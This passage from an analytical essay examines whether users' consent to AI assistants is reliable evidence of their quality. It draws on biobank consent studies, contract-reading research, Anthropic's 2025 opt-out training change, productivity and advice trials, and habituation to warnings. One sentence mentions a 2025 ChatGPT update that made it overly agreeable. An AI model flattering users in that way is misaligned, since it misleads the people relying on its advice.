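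Many of the changes followed one of two events. In the week after receiving their test results, 42 people made 202 changes. Another 43 people made 219 changes after an email invited them to take a last look at their choices, warning that the portal would close in three months and the choices would then become final. The test results may have prompted changes more by accident, since people who logged in to read them would have seen the link to the questions just below.

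Two widely reported data breaches had almost no effect on participants' answers. In September 2022, the telecommunications company Optus announced that a cyberattack had exposed customers' information, and no participant appears to have changed an answer. The next month, after news of a health data breach at the insurer Medibank, one person changed five answers, all to more restrictive ones. Neither company had anything to do with Mackenzie's Mission, so participants could reasonably have thought that the breaches were irrelevant to its security. Still, all of them faced the risk of a breach, and the news prompted hardly anyone to revisit their answers. If people update their consent only when researchers prompt them, the record will miss doubts raised by outside events.

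### Does information produce refusal?

In Mackenzie's Mission, people who had contacted the study with a question about data, or whose partner had, said yes much less often than respondents overall. There were 22 such couples, and their questions were most often about how the study would store or use data. Of these 44 people, 19 answered the ten questions, nearly twice the usual rate. Only 26.3% of their answers were yes, compared with 65.8% for everyone who answered. For health and medical research, 32% of them agreed, compared with 82% of everyone who answered.

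If the information caused the refusals, that would weaken the argument from consent. It would suggest that many other participants said yes only because they hadn't asked, and that a better-informed group would refuse far more often. Haas and colleagues instead believe that people asked because they already had concerns, and were likely to refuse anyway.

Two details support them. The pilot participants, who had a staff member beside them and more opportunity to ask questions, refused no more often than other people but were less often unsure (2.5% of their answers, compared with 7.2% among portal users who had no help). The couples who had made enquiries were unsure most often, at 12.1%, which suggests that the replies they received had not settled the matter for them.

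This is only suggestive. Staff who guide someone through a form may not volunteer the facts that a worried person would ask about. The 190 answers also came from only 19 people, some of whom may have been partners, so a few people with firm opinions could account for much of the gap. To find out, researchers could record people's answers before and after each enquiry. Better still, they could send the same facts to a random half of the participants who had not asked. Comparing the partner who enquired with the one who didn't would help less, because couples talk.

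Whichever explanation is right, an enquiry predicted refusal well. It also came with a reason, unlike a click on "no". Hirschman saw complaints as having the same advantage over silent departures.

### Settled trust or disuse

Nearly everyone in these projects kept their first choices. Participants may have thought about the question once, decided they trusted the researchers, and had no reason to reopen it. Or they may have forgotten about the account, in which case the stored choices record what they wanted several years ago.

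Counting how often people change their choices can't show which reading is right, because we would expect very few changes under either. If people who had come to disapprove were as likely to leave their choices alone as people who were content, an unchanged choice would be no evidence of approval. Seeing how people respond when asked again is more useful.

Researchers running long-term studies sometimes have to ask participants for consent again before using samples in a way that the original consent did not clearly cover. Wallace, Gourna and colleagues (2015) collected the results of several such re-consent efforts in *Respecting Autonomy Over Time*.

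| Study | Reason for asking again | People asked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| HUNT, a Norwegian health study | Adding genetic research | 61,426 | 1.9% withdrew |
| MONICA, an international heart study | Academic and commercial genetic research on stored blood | 1,409 | 93% agreed to academic use, 91% to commercial use |
| Adult Changes in Thought, United States | Depositing data in a federal database | 1,340 | 86% agreed, 11% declined |
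| A British prostate cancer project, two sites | Research on any disease, not only cancer | 392 | 88% agreed, 11% declined |
| Cognitive Function and Ageing Study, United Kingdom | The first consent had explained the uses of samples poorly | 224 | 88% agreed |

On the whole, these figures favour settled trust. Most participants agreed when researchers asked them about new uses, even ones that professionals regarded as a serious change. But 11% declined in both the American study and the prostate cancer project, whereas fewer than 0.2% of CHRIS participants changed anything in seven years. The comparison is rough, because people may object to a new use even if they accepted the old ones, but it suggests that a platform that waits for people to log in will record much less disagreement than asking them directly would.

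Silence is also hard to interpret when people are asked. MONICA lost 13% of its members over the exercise, mainly because they refused or did not reply. *KiGGS Wave 2 longitudinal component* reports that in a large German study of children's health, only 4% of the original participants had declined further contact by the second follow-up, but the researchers could not recruit 21.4% for either follow-up. Some of those families had surely just moved house, but others may have stayed silent because it was the easiest way to refuse.

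Wallace and colleagues also caution that agreement rates may be high because people are pleased to be asked. In the American study, 90% of participants thought it important that the researchers had asked them, and two thirds said it would have been unacceptable only to inform them. If being asked makes people more willing to agree, renewals partly reflect their appreciation of being consulted.

The lupus clinic of a hospital in Düsseldorf comes closest to asking for the same consent repeatedly. Patients there sign a new broad consent form each time they give a sample to its biobank. Richter, Filla and colleagues (2023), in *Sustained agreement rates in the longitudinal assessment of lupus patients*, found that 119 patients had signed at least twice, with a median of 526 days between the first two forms. On the second form, at least 97.5% agreed to each item, and nobody refused the same item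 on two consecutive visits. Failure to use the consent system can't explain this agreement, since each patient had the form in hand. However, the person collecting the signature was sometimes the patient's own doctor. All 119 were also willing to give another sample, so patients who had lost faith in the biobank might not have been among them.

In an American study that points the other way, Pacyna and colleagues interviewed participants in a biobank about whether their next of kin should have access to their samples after their death. According to the systematic review *Exploring perspectives of interest‐holders on the use of health and genomic data*, 40% gave a different answer from the one they had given on joining. The biobank's records alone would not have shown these changes. People may have weaker opinions about what happens after their death than about commercial research, so the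 rate could well be lower for other questions.

Participants can also trust a study without remembering what they agreed to. Wallace and Miola (2021), in *Adding dynamic consent to a longitudinal cohort study*, held focus groups with participants in EXCEED, a British health study with more than 10,000 members. The volunteers belonged to the study's engagement group and were probably among its keenest supporters. They trusted the researchers a great deal and saw no strong need for a consent platform, but many had trouble remembering what taking part involved. One woman said that she probably couldn't say quite what she had agreed to, and that a reminder would be useful. Her continued participation is good evidence that she trusts the people running EXCEED, but not much evidence that she accepts terms she has forgotten.

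A biobank could test fairly cheaply whether participants' consent choices stay the same because of trust or inattention. It could send a random sample of participants a blank consent form with a short account of how researchers had used their data, then compare the new answers with the stored ones. If the stability came from trust, the answers should mostly match, and people should be able to say roughly what they had allowed. The biobank could also count visits that end without a change, since a participant who reads her choices and leaves them as they were has in effect renewed her consent, unlike one who last logged in nine years ago. Finally, a biobank that was about to start sharing data with companies could tell participants in random order before the sharing began and see whether they changed their choices after hearing the news.

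### Are the platforms worth having?

Supporters of dynamic consent argue that participants deserve control over their samples whether or not they use it to change their choices, and surveys suggest that many want this control. *Public preferences towards data management and governance in Swiss biobanks* reports that 39.0% of Swiss residents asked about a hypothetical biobank wished to decide about each new project, while only 17.7% preferred to decide once. The CTRL pilot found that exercising control is harder than saying in a survey that one wants it.

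Mascalzoni and colleagues also argue that choice keeps people in a study. Someone who no longer wants to share data abroad can switch off that permission and stay, when she might otherwise have left or never joined. They recruited well over their minimum target of 10,000 people, and later used the platform to quickly contact more than 4,000 people for a study of COVID-19. They answer the objection that repeated requests wear people out by saying that CHRIS respects participants' preferences about how often it contacts them.

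The retention argument is plausible, but CHRIS can't establish it because everyone in the study had dynamic consent, so there was no comparison group. Mascalzoni and colleagues acknowledge that they did not formally assess outcomes. They also credit their success to factors unrelated to the software, such as staff who spoke the local German dialect and the support of family doctors. The CTRL pilot did have a comparison group. CTRL users did not differ from other participants in trust, satisfaction, regret or knowledge of genetic testing, but the pilot had too few participants to support a firm conclusion.

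Bruns and Winkler reject the claim that asking donors about each study respects them more than broad consent does. They argue that if donors need more information, researchers can simply tell them about new studies and let them withdraw. *Critical consideration towards broad consent by patient experts* draws on interviews to propose a similar model called "dynamic broad consent", in which donors agree once in general terms, then receive regular updates and can withdraw from particular studies. This may respect donors well enough, but it would probably make a poor oversight signal. The 50 people whom the CTRL team notified had nearly the same arrangement, and none of them responded.

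Bruns and Winkler also doubt that more choices mean more autonomy. They imagine a donor named Melvin who allows one study to use his genetic data and rejects another. He may have decided on a whim, pressed the wrong button, or reacted unconsciously to the sex of the lead researcher. They conclude that respecting his autonomy does not require acting on such choices. That is debatable as a point about authorisation, since people don't normally need a good reason to keep their data to themselves. The example is a stronger objection to treating consent as evidence, because the platform would record the same rejection in all three cases.

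More recent assessments have been cautious. *Transparency and ongoing communication with participants in brain organoid research* (Cohn, Doerr and colleagues, 2025) describes the deliberations of eleven experts on research with brain organoids, small pieces of neural tissue grown from donated cells. The experts judged the evidence for dynamic consent too weak to recommend adopting it widely. They worried about its cost and unpredictable withdrawals, and predicted that researchers would avoid cell lines subject to it.

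Seven participants in such research answered the same survey as the experts. All seven thought that consent forms should routinely let donors rule out particular uses, such as transplanting their cells into animals. As a group, they also favoured consent that expires, so that researchers would have to ask again. The experts were divided on both points. Those who opposed letting donors rule out particular uses argued, among other things, that ticking a box is not a reliable sign of someone's values. Cohn and colleagues nevertheless say that if clearer information led some people to decline, this would show that the consent process was working.

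*Dynamic Consent for Secondary Use of Health Data* (Phuyal, Bhandari and colleagues, 2026) finds that dynamic consent fits the European Union's data-protection rules well, but that evidence for its benefits is limited and the software is expensive. When participants withdraw, nobody can easily remove their data from a finished analysis or a trained machine-learning model. The European Health Data Space, a law whose main provisions on research apply from 2029, will let official bodies issue permits for many large studies without relying on each patient's consent. Biobanks in Europe may therefore have fewer occasions to ask for consent, and these studies will produce few individual answers to learn from.

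### A stored sample and an assistant in daily use

A biobank donor usually gives blood and then has little further involvement. She can't observe how researchers treat her data, and she might never find out if someone identified her from it. A person who uses an AI assistant every day sees much of what it does, and can draw on hundreds of experiences with it when she renews her consent. Her renewal should therefore be better evidence than the donor's about things she can notice, such as whether the assistant saves her time. But she knows about as little as the donor about what the company does with her conversations afterwards.

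Donors and users also have different reasons for agreeing. Bruns and Winkler point out that biobank research poses no direct risk to donors' health. Donors seldom expect to gain much from it themselves, and they agree mostly because they want to help and trust the people in charge. Users of an AI assistant want something for themselves, and the risks they accept include bad advice as well as lost privacy. Agreement rates above 90% among donors are therefore a poor guide to how many customers a company should expect to agree, whether or not those customers are satisfied.

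A user who relies on an assistant at work and consults it about her decisions also can't withdraw as easily as a biobank donor, because withdrawing would disrupt her work and the assistant could talk her out of it.

Biobanks struggle to get participants to revisit their consent choices. The CTRL team had to send emails, and Mackenzie's Mission prompted its last burst of changes by announcing that the portal would close. The maker of an assistant, by contrast, could ask its users at any time, because they open the app every day. Getting them to think about the answer would be harder, since they would have opened the app to do something else.

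## What users know when they agree

The argument from consent assumes that users know what matters about an assistant, including its risks. Software companies usually try to inform people through clickwrap, a contract that someone accepts by clicking a button or box. Researchers began measuring how many people read such contracts long before chatbots existed, and they found that almost nobody does.

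### Who reads the terms

Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2014), in *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?*, tracked 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 software companies to see how many potential buyers opened the licence agreement. The agreement sets out what a buyer may do with the software and what the seller owes if it fails. Only one or two in every 1,000 opened it, and most of those read only a small part.

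An earlier, more detailed version of the study, a working paper by Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2009), covers 66 companies. A research firm recorded every web page that participating American households opened and how long they stayed there. In January 2007, these households made 120,545 visits to software retailers and opened a licence in 55 of them. The median time on the licence was 29 seconds, although the average licence was about 2,300 words long and would have taken at least eight minutes to read. Shoppers were more likely to open the licences of small companies and of free software, so perhaps they check when they are suspicious and otherwise rely on a company's reputation.

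Bakos and colleagues left out shops that made buyers click "I agree", so their figures only cover buyers who didn't have to click. Requiring a click seems to make little difference. Marotta-Wurgler (2011), in *Will Increased Disclosure Help?*, tracked 47,399 households' visits to 81 software retailers and found that people were only about 0.36 percent more likely to view a licence when they had to accept it explicitly.

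Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2018), in *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, tested what people would agree to without noticing. They invited 543 undergraduates to join NameDrop, a social network that didn't exist. A "quick join" button let students accept the privacy policy without opening it, and 74% used it. Everyone then saw the terms of service, which would have taken about 15 minutes to read, but students spent an average of 51 seconds on them. The terms said that NameDrop would share users' data with the US National Security Agency and with employers, and that users would pay for the service with their first-born child. About 93% of the students agreed to the terms, and 98% missed these clauses.

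Older people are more likely to say that they worry about privacy and read policies. *Older Adults and “the Biggest Lie on the Internet”* (Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch, 2022) reports a second experiment, which offered NameDrop to 500 Americans aged 50 and over. This time the terms demanded a kidney or another "redundant organ", and 83.4% accepted.

These results limit how much evidence a click can provide that terms are decent. Even if every student would have accepted decent terms, a student would be only 1.08 times as likely to accept them as to accept terms that claimed a child. For older adults and terms that claimed a kidney, the ratio is at most 1.2. An observer who was 80% confident that some terms were decent should therefore become at most about 81% confident after a student accepted them, or 83% after an older adult did. Refusals were more informative, as they were in the renewal examples.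 The students who declined had spent an average of 90 seconds longer on the terms than those who accepted.

Nobody in these experiments joined a real network, and the older adults were told they were evaluating a site before its launch and could delete their accounts afterwards. People with more at stake might have read more carefully. But the software shoppers were visiting real shops, some with their payment details ready, and they read even less.

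### Good reasons not to read

These people were not necessarily careless, because reading every policy would take a great deal of time. In *The Cost of Reading Privacy Policies*, McDonald and Cranor estimated that an American internet user visited nearly 1,500 different sites a year. The typical policy on a popular website had about 2,500 words and took ten minutes to read, so reading each site's policy once would take 244 hours a year. They valued that time at $781 billion a year for the whole country, when all online advertising in the United States was worth about $21 billion.

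Understanding a policy takes more than reading the words. When McDonald and Cranor asked people five questions about a policy in front of them, the median time to find the answers was between 18 and 26 minutes, depending on the policy. Somebody who doesn't expect the answers to be worth that much time has a good reason to skip the document, especially since reading it doesn't let her change the terms.

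This calculation is different for an AI assistant, because someone who uses one assistant every day doesn't need to read 1,500 policies. The privacy policies of companies that offer language models average 3,346 words, about 50% longer than ordinary software policies in 2019, according to *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (Tao, Pan and colleagues, 2025). Reading one takes 13 minutes at normal speed, which seems a short time to spend understanding a product that might hold a year of someone's private conversations.

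A reader would learn little in those 13 minutes. Tao and colleagues found that the policies require a college reading level, and that about three quarters of their sentences contain a vague word such as "might" or "sometimes". Mistral, a French developer, once said it used "best practices" to filter personal information out of its training data, and later changed this to "good practices". A reader can't tell from either phrase how much personal information remains.

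A user's knowledge also goes out of date. Tao and colleagues collected 22 versions of OpenAI's privacy policy from February 2021 to June 2025, about one every two and a half months.

### Could a few careful readers protect everyone?

Some economists reply that most people don't have to read the contract. In 1979, Alan Schwartz and Louis Wilde argued that a minority of informed buyers can protect everyone else from bad terms. If a seller can't tell who has read the contract, it has to offer everyone the same terms, and bad terms will drive the readers away. If there are enough readers, losing them costs the seller more than it saves by giving the rest bad terms.

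Bakos and colleagues worked out how many readers this would take. Suppose that good terms, such as a year of free support, cost the seller 20% of the price, and that other costs per copy are negligible. With good terms, the seller keeps 80% of the price on every sale. With bad terms, the seller keeps the full price but loses every buyer who reads them. Good terms therefore pay only if at least 20% of buyers are readers, and they observed about 0.1%. At that rate, good terms would pay only if they cost the seller no more than about 0.1% of the price.

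Even the few users who read the terms may not push companies to improve them. In *Does Contract Disclosure Matter?*, Marotta-Wurgler found that people who opened a software licence were equally likely to buy the product however one-sided the licence was. They may not have understood what they read, or may have wanted the product anyway.

An informed minority would also have to be fairly large to show up in an assistant's renewal figures. Suppose 0.2% of users know the facts and behave like the attentive users in the earlier example, 95% of whom renew a good assistant and 40% a bad one. If everyone else renews at the same rate either way, a bad assistant with 100,000 users would lose about 110 more of them than a good one would, and chance alone can move the total by nearly that much.

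Bakos and colleagues point out that sellers might still be kept honest by concern for their reputation. People who read terms professionally can damage that reputation by publishing what they find. For AI assistants, these people include academics, lawyers and groups that track changes to online contracts. Users may learn what the terms say mostly through them, if they learn it at all.

### What a user would need to know

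*The No Reading Problem in Consumer Contract Law* proposes giving up the ideal that consumers should read contracts. Sellers would instead find out what buyers expect, then put only the unexpected and unfavourable terms in a standard warning box, with the most important first. This idea is useful for assistants too, because a user can be informed without knowing everything about one, as long as she knows the facts that would surprise her and might change her decision.

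Users may not know how companies use their conversations. King, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, examined 28 documents from six large American developers and concluded that all six appeared to train their models on users' chats by default. Some kept chats indefinitely. Meta contractors told reporters that they regularly saw identifiable personal information in the conversations they reviewed. Companies usually didn't train on business customers' chats unless those customers opted in, so they were evidently able to ask first.

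A user could easily miss these facts even if she read the privacy policy. In nearly every case, King and colleagues found practices in secondary documents that were missing from the main policy. They had to consult six documents for OpenAI alone. Amazon addressed training AI on chats in a notice inside its chatbot, but not in its main policy.

Besides knowing about data, an informed user who takes medical or financial questions to an assistant needs some idea of how often it gets them wrong. A warning that answers may contain mistakes doesn't help her much, because she should use an assistant that errs once in twenty answers very differently from one that errs once in ten thousand. She needs the error rate for the kind of question she asks, not just an overall average, since the assistant might be excellent at drafting letters and poor at drug interactions.

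That rate can change while the product's name stays the same. The people using ChatGPT when OpenAI released its overly agreeable update in 2025 had formed their opinions of it while using an earlier version. To make an informed choice afterwards, they would have needed to know how its behaviour had changed, which they couldn't have learned from a version number.

Finally, a developer can disclose only what it has found out, so an honest notice would have to include inconclusive tests and risks the developer could not rule out. This uncertainty is harder to explain than a known risk. A patient can weigh a one-in-a-thousand chance of a known side effect, but if she is told that the likelihood is unknown, she mainly learns how far to trust the other figures.

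### Anthropic asks again

In August 2025, Anthropic asked existing Claude users to make a new decision about their data. Until then, its policy had allowed training on a consumer's chats only if the person had explicitly opted in. Wheeler (2025) recorded the change for the Open Terms Archive in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*. Under the new terms, Anthropic could train on the chats unless the person switched off the setting that allowed it.

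ICAI's *Anthropic’s Claude to Begin AI Training on User Chats by Default* (2025) describes the pop-up window shown to existing users, which had a prominent "Accept" button and a smaller switch, labelled "Help improve Claude", that was already on. Anyone who pressed the button without touching the switch accepted the new terms and also allowed training. To refuse training but keep using Claude, a user had to notice the switch and turn it off before accepting the terms.

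Users could also press "Not now" and decide later. Goldfarb's *Updates to Anthropic’s Claude AI Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025), a law firm's note to its clients, gave the deadline as 28 September. Anthropic's own announcement (2025) gave it as 8 October, after which users had to choose a setting to keep using Claude.

If a user allowed training, Anthropic could keep the data for five years instead of 30 days. This applied only to new or resumed chats. Users could reverse their choice in the settings at any time, but that affected only future chats, because Anthropic could not withdraw data it had already used for training.

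Refusal also had limits. Tao and colleagues, who studied the earlier policy, found that Anthropic would use a conversation for training if its safety team had flagged it. Wheeler notes that the new terms also let Anthropic process some content from people who had opted out.

This window informed people much better than ordinary clickwrap does. It reached users inside the product, concerned a specific change, and gave them several weeks to decide. Anyone who read it could learn what Anthropic wanted and how to say no. Every active user of Claude had to respond to it, whereas few biobank participants ever opened the pages where they could change their choices.

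The switch allowing training was on by default, which made the answers hard to interpret. Someone who thought about training and approved of it left the same record as someone who pressed the largest button to get back to work. Leaving the switch on was therefore weak evidence of approval, although users who turned it off had almost certainly noticed the question and objected. Anthropic could have learned more by asking the question with no answer preselected.

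A low refusal rate would not show that users were content. Tao and colleagues cite a survey of 211 chatbot users, only 7% of whom had opted out of training. Many respondents misunderstood what opting out or requesting deletion would do. Some of the other 93% may have been happy to contribute, but we can't tell from the survey how many had ever seen the setting.

Anthropic's question was also about data. Even if every user had read the window carefully and answered sincerely, the results would have shown how many people trusted Anthropic with their chats, not whether Claude's advice was good.

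### Consent by voice

Speech makes it even harder to inform people. In the ride-hailing example, Alexa's request for data is very brief, yet the exchange already takes about twenty seconds. *Can you meaningfully consent in eight seconds?* points out that Alexa names the service but not the company behind it. Before Alexa asks for permission, the service itself explains why it wants the data.

Listeners can't easily tell whether Alexa or an outside service is speaking, because both use the same voice. Many people believe that Amazon makes all the services available through Alexa, so they may mistake an outside developer's explanation for Amazon's. A dishonest developer could imitate the whole consent exchange. Users could grant permission by speaking but couldn't withdraw it that way, and they weren't told during the exchange that they could withdraw it at all.

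Seymour and colleagues asked eight experts on privacy, security and regulation to rate 41 possible requirements for spoken consent. The experts readily agreed on seven, including that the assistant should explain how to withdraw consent, accept a spoken command for doing so, and use a different voice when asking for permission. These requirements would be fairly easy to meet.

Several of the experts also said that if speech alone had to meet the legal standard for informed consent, the assistant would have to recite so much that nobody could bear to use it. In practice, the spoken question would have to rely on a written privacy policy, which people don't read. That policy may also be missing or defective. In 2021, 36% of the Alexa services that collected personal data had broken or problematic privacy policies. Neither of these papers tested users, so they don't show how much people understand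 when Alexa asks for their consent.

### Can experience replace disclosure?

People learn about most products by using them, and regular users of an assistant have plenty of experience with it. Perhaps it doesn't matter that they skipped the terms if they have since learned what the assistant is like.

How well users can judge an assistant depends on which of its qualities they are judging. McDonald and Cranor use a distinction from the economics of advertising. Buyers can check some qualities of a product before they buy it, such as its colour. They can check others only by using it, such as whether a shampoo makes hair shinier. A third group, called credence attributes, remains hidden even after use. For example, people can't taste how much of a vitamin is in a food, which is one argument for printing the amount on the label.

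An assistant has attributes of all three kinds. Its price is visible in advance. After a few days, a user knows whether its tone suits her and whether its recipes work. The company's use of her chats is a credence attribute, because the conversations feel the same whether or not someone later trains a model on them.

People can misjudge whether AI saves them time, even after using it. METR, a non-profit organisation that measures what AI systems can do, ran a trial with 16 programmers who had worked for years on large open-source projects (*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, 2025). The programmers supplied 246 real tasks from those projects, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. Before the trial, they expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24%. Afterwards, they believed it had cut it by 20%. Tasks actually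 took 19% longer when they were allowed to use AI.

These were skilled programmers doing familiar work, and they had just spent weeks with the tools. Their mistake is understandable, because they did each task only once and couldn't see how long a task done with AI would have taken without it. They may also have found the work less tiring and mistaken that for speed. If so, they could have a good reason to keep the tool, even though the reason they would give is that it saves time.

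The slowdown finding is now out of date. METR began a second trial later in 2025 and described the results in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026). Programmers who had taken part in the first trial finished about 18% faster with AI, and newly recruited ones about 4% faster, though the uncertainty range for each estimate included no effect. METR still thought that AI was probably speeding programmers up by early 2026, and by more than the trial measured, because the trial was missing many of the tasks where AI helped most. Between 30% and 50% of the programmers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI.

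A programmer who said in 2026 that AI made him faster was therefore probably right, but programmers had said the same in early 2025, when it was false. Because their belief hardly changed when the facts did, it was poor evidence either time of whether AI made them faster. The second trial also shows that a tool's benefits can become harder to measure as people grow fond of it, since a fair comparison needs some of them to work without it.

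Personal advice is harder to judge than programming speed. Luettgau and colleagues ran a randomised trial with about 2,300 people in Britain (*People readily follow personal advice from AI*, 2025). Some discussed their health, career or relationships with OpenAI's GPT-4o for twenty minutes, while a comparison group had a casual conversation with it. Two to three weeks later, about three quarters of those who had received advice said they had acted on it, but their well-being was no better than the comparison group's.

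The trial shows that people's willingness to act on an assistant's advice is not a sign that they benefit from it. A company that counted how often users took its assistant's suggestions would have recorded a high number here, despite no lasting gain in well-being. The advice may still have been good, since one conversation may be too little to affect anybody's well-being for weeks, and a person can solve a small problem without becoming measurably happier. The trial also relied on participants' own reports of whether they had followed the advice.

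Like METR's programmers, the participants could not see what would have happened without the assistant. Someone who takes an assistant's advice about a quarrel with her sister will know whether they made up, but not whether they would have made up anyway. Researchers can estimate the difference for a group by randomly assigning who gets the advice, but an individual user has no such comparison.

Users are therefore good judges of some benefits and poor judges of others.

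| What the user is judging | How well experience informs her |
|---|---|
| Whether the assistant is pleasant and easy to use | Well; she is the authority on this |
| Whether a simple task succeeded, such as booking a car | Well; the result is soon obvious |
| Whether an answer is correct | Well in subjects she knows, badly in those she asks about because she doesn't |
| How much time it saves on long tasks | Badly; she can't see how long the task would have taken without it |
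| Whether its advice improves her life | Badly; the effects are slow and have many other causes |
| What happens to her data | Hardly at all |
| How often it fails in rare but serious ways | Hardly at all |

A single task can fall into several of these rows. A programmer can check in a minute whether the assistant's code runs, but he may not discover for months that it contains a security flaw. His satisfaction that day is good evidence that the code runs but almost no evidence about whether it is secure.

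Experience misleads users most about rare failures, because a long run of good results feels like proof of safety. Suppose an assistant gives dangerous advice in one conversation out of every 10,000. Someone who has five conversations a day will have about 1,800 in a year. About five in six such users would get through the year without receiving dangerous advice, and could truthfully say when they renewed that they had never had a problem. Among a million of these users, the failure would occur about 180,000 times that year, so the developer would have ample data to estimate its frequency even though most users had never seen it.

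## What repetition does to consent

A user can know exactly what an assistant does and still answer a question about it without thinking. The argument from consent therefore needs its second premise, that users pay attention each time they are asked. Every request makes the next one more familiar, and people tend to stop reading what they recognise. This can undermine the purpose of asking again, which is to make consent better evidence by letting people take new facts into account.

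### When consent becomes routine

Ploug and Holm (2012), in *Pharmaceutical information systems and possible implementations of informed consent*, examined this problem in a Danish database that holds two years of each patient's prescriptions. They ranked 18 ways of asking patients for permission by how much control each one gives. The top-ranked system asks before anyone records a drug and again whenever someone wants to look at the record. In theory, it protects autonomy better than any of the others, but it would ask a patient with several illnesses for permission so often that she might begin to agree out of habit.

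Ploug and Holm call this routinisation, and they argue that routine consent no longer protects autonomy. Consent protects a person's autonomy when she reflects on a proposal, comparing it with her own goals, plans and values. If she agrees without making that comparison, the request hasn't protected her autonomy, however politely or often the hospital asks.

They based their model of routine consent on software installation and identified four conditions that encourage it: there is too much information to manage, requests come often, people badly want what they get by agreeing, and they expect the terms to be reasonable. Only the frequency of requests involves repetition, so a person can treat even a rare request as routine. In *The consent process*, patients having chemotherapy described signing the consent form as "standard procedure", something the hospital needed and they could not really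 decline.

The 2012 article conceded that the argument needed evidence. Ploug and Holm (2013), in *Informed consent and routinisation*, provided some with a large survey that found routine consent in several kinds of online interaction, including the exchange of health information. The degree of routine varied with the kind of information, so people seem to pay more attention to some consent requests than to others.

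A habit can express a judgement. Suppose a patient thinks carefully, decides that any doctor treating her may see her prescriptions, and from then on says yes automatically. Her later answers apply a policy she chose, so they still seem to count as authorisation, and it would be odd to say that they violate her autonomy. But they provide no evidence beyond her first answer, and she will go on giving them if the hospital changes what it does with the record.

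Refusals can become routine too. A person who presses "reject all" on every cookie banner tells a website nothing about what they think of its particular cookies. In the earlier calculations, a refusal was more informative than an approval, but that holds only while people don't refuse by reflex.

Frequent requests can also make people stop answering. *Broad consent for biobanks is best* (Mikkelsen, Gjerris and colleagues, 2019) warns that asking donors about every study will produce either fewer participants or "watered-down consent". A biobank would notice fewer participants from its falling response rate, but watered-down consent is harder to detect because donors still say yes on the forms.

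### Does good communication prevent it?

Mascalzoni and colleagues, who run the CHRIS study in South Tyrol, think this worry rests on a misconception. They point to participants' control over how often the study contacts them, and conclude from their experience that the theoretical problems "do not materialize in practice when dynamic consent is ethically applied".

CHRIS hardly tested whether repeated consent requests wear people out. Participants gave broad consent within set areas of research, such as heart disease and neurology, and did not have to approve each study. The researchers who designed the project considered repeated re-consent too costly and burdensome. Participants regularly received news about the study, but they could ignore it and did not have to agree to anything. CHRIS therefore shows that a project can avoid wearing people out if it seldom asks them for a decision.

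Its other evidence doesn't settle the matter either. The participants surveyed in 2014 said they valued regular communication and the chance to change their choices, but people can value an option they never use. Hardly anyone changed a choice, which we would expect whether participants were content or not paying attention. The phrase "ethically applied" also makes the claim difficult to disprove, since any case of participants tiring of requests could be blamed on a badly run project. A proper test would ask randomly chosen groups of participants the same kind of question at different intervals, then check how much each group remembered of what it had agreed to.

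Ploug and Holm's remedy, which they call meta consent, is to let people decide how often to be asked. A person might accept all public research in advance but insist on a separate question for each commercial study. In *Eliciting meta consent for future secondary research use of health data* (2017), they offered these choices to 1,000 Danes through a phone app, and 221 completed it. About 30% of those 221 wanted to be asked each time for public research, and 62% for private commercial research. The app told users roughly how many requests their settings would bring, but no requests were sent, so the results don't show how people would respond to them. Someone who chose to decide every time might read the requests carefully in the first month but approve them without reading by the sixth.

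### How habituation works

Habituation is a weakening of the response to something that keeps recurring without consequence. With consent requests, it might develop as follows.

1. The first request is new and interrupts the user, so she reads at least part of it. She agrees, and nothing bad happens.
2. The same request appears again. She already knows what it looks like, and looking at it closely tells her nothing she didn't know.
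3. She learns that "yes" returns her to her work at once, whereas "no" leads to delay or another question. Any harm from a mistaken yes comes much later, if she ever notices it.
4. She starts to recognise the box by its shape and the position of its buttons, and clicks before reading the words.
5. The response spreads to other boxes that look similar, including the rare one that matters.

Several parts of this sequence have experimental support. In *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018) scanned people's brains and tracked their eyes while showing them security warnings over a five-day working week. Attention fell with repetition and recovered only partly between days, but it fell much less when the warnings varied in appearance. In a second experiment, people who installed apps on their own phones over three weeks heeded permission warnings less and less, though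 the decline was smaller for those whose warnings varied.

Habituation is largely involuntary, but ignoring a request can also be a reasonable decision. If a programmer's agent asks for permission 200 times a day and each request takes 15 seconds to read properly, he will spend 50 minutes a day reading them. If one request in 5,000 is dangerous, that comes to about 21 hours for every dangerous request. Unless a mistake would set him back by more than half a week's work, he may be better off not reading. These figures are invented, but they show why telling users to pay attention is unlikely to help much. A new colour scheme might make a habituated user notice the requests again, but it wouldn't give this programmer a reason to read them.

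Repetition can affect consent to an assistant as a whole even if the question comes only once a year. A yearly question is too rare for people to get used to it, but there is good evidence that they treat it like the other boxes they have clicked away that week.

### Consent dialogs, app permissions and browser warnings

*Trained to Accept?* (Böhme and Köpsell, 2010) reports a field experiment in which about 80,000 users of an online privacy tool each saw one of several versions of a consent dialog. Some versions asked politely and had buttons whose wording made clear that the choice was voluntary, while others looked more like a software licence agreement. People agreed most often when the dialog resembled a licence agreement and less often when it was polite and presented the choice as voluntary, even though politeness usually makes people more willing to comply.

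More than half the users answered in under eight seconds, too little time to read the whole text. Böhme and Köpsell argue that years of licence agreements had trained people to press "accept" on anything similar. These users had a privacy tool, so they presumably cared more than most about what happened to their data. Their agreement is hard to use as evidence, because the yes rate rose as the dialog gave people less reason to think they had a choice.

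Felt and colleagues (2012), in *Android Permissions*, studied the permissions list that Android phones then showed before installing an app. They surveyed 308 users online and watched 25 others in a laboratory. In both groups, 17% paid attention to the permissions when installing an app. Only 3% of the online group correctly answered all three questions about what specific permissions allowed. Users at that time had to accept the entire list or give up the app, so they had little to gain from studying it. The minority who paid attention still matters, because some of them understood the permissions reasonably well and could have warned others in reviews.

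People do pay attention to some of what a computer puts in front of them. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) uses data from Firefox and Chrome on more than 25 million security warnings that people saw while browsing.

| Warning | Share of warnings that users clicked through |
|---|---|
| Firefox, malware and phishing | About a tenth |
| Chrome, malware and phishing | About a quarter |
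| Firefox, insecure connection | About a third |
| Chrome, insecure connection | 70% |

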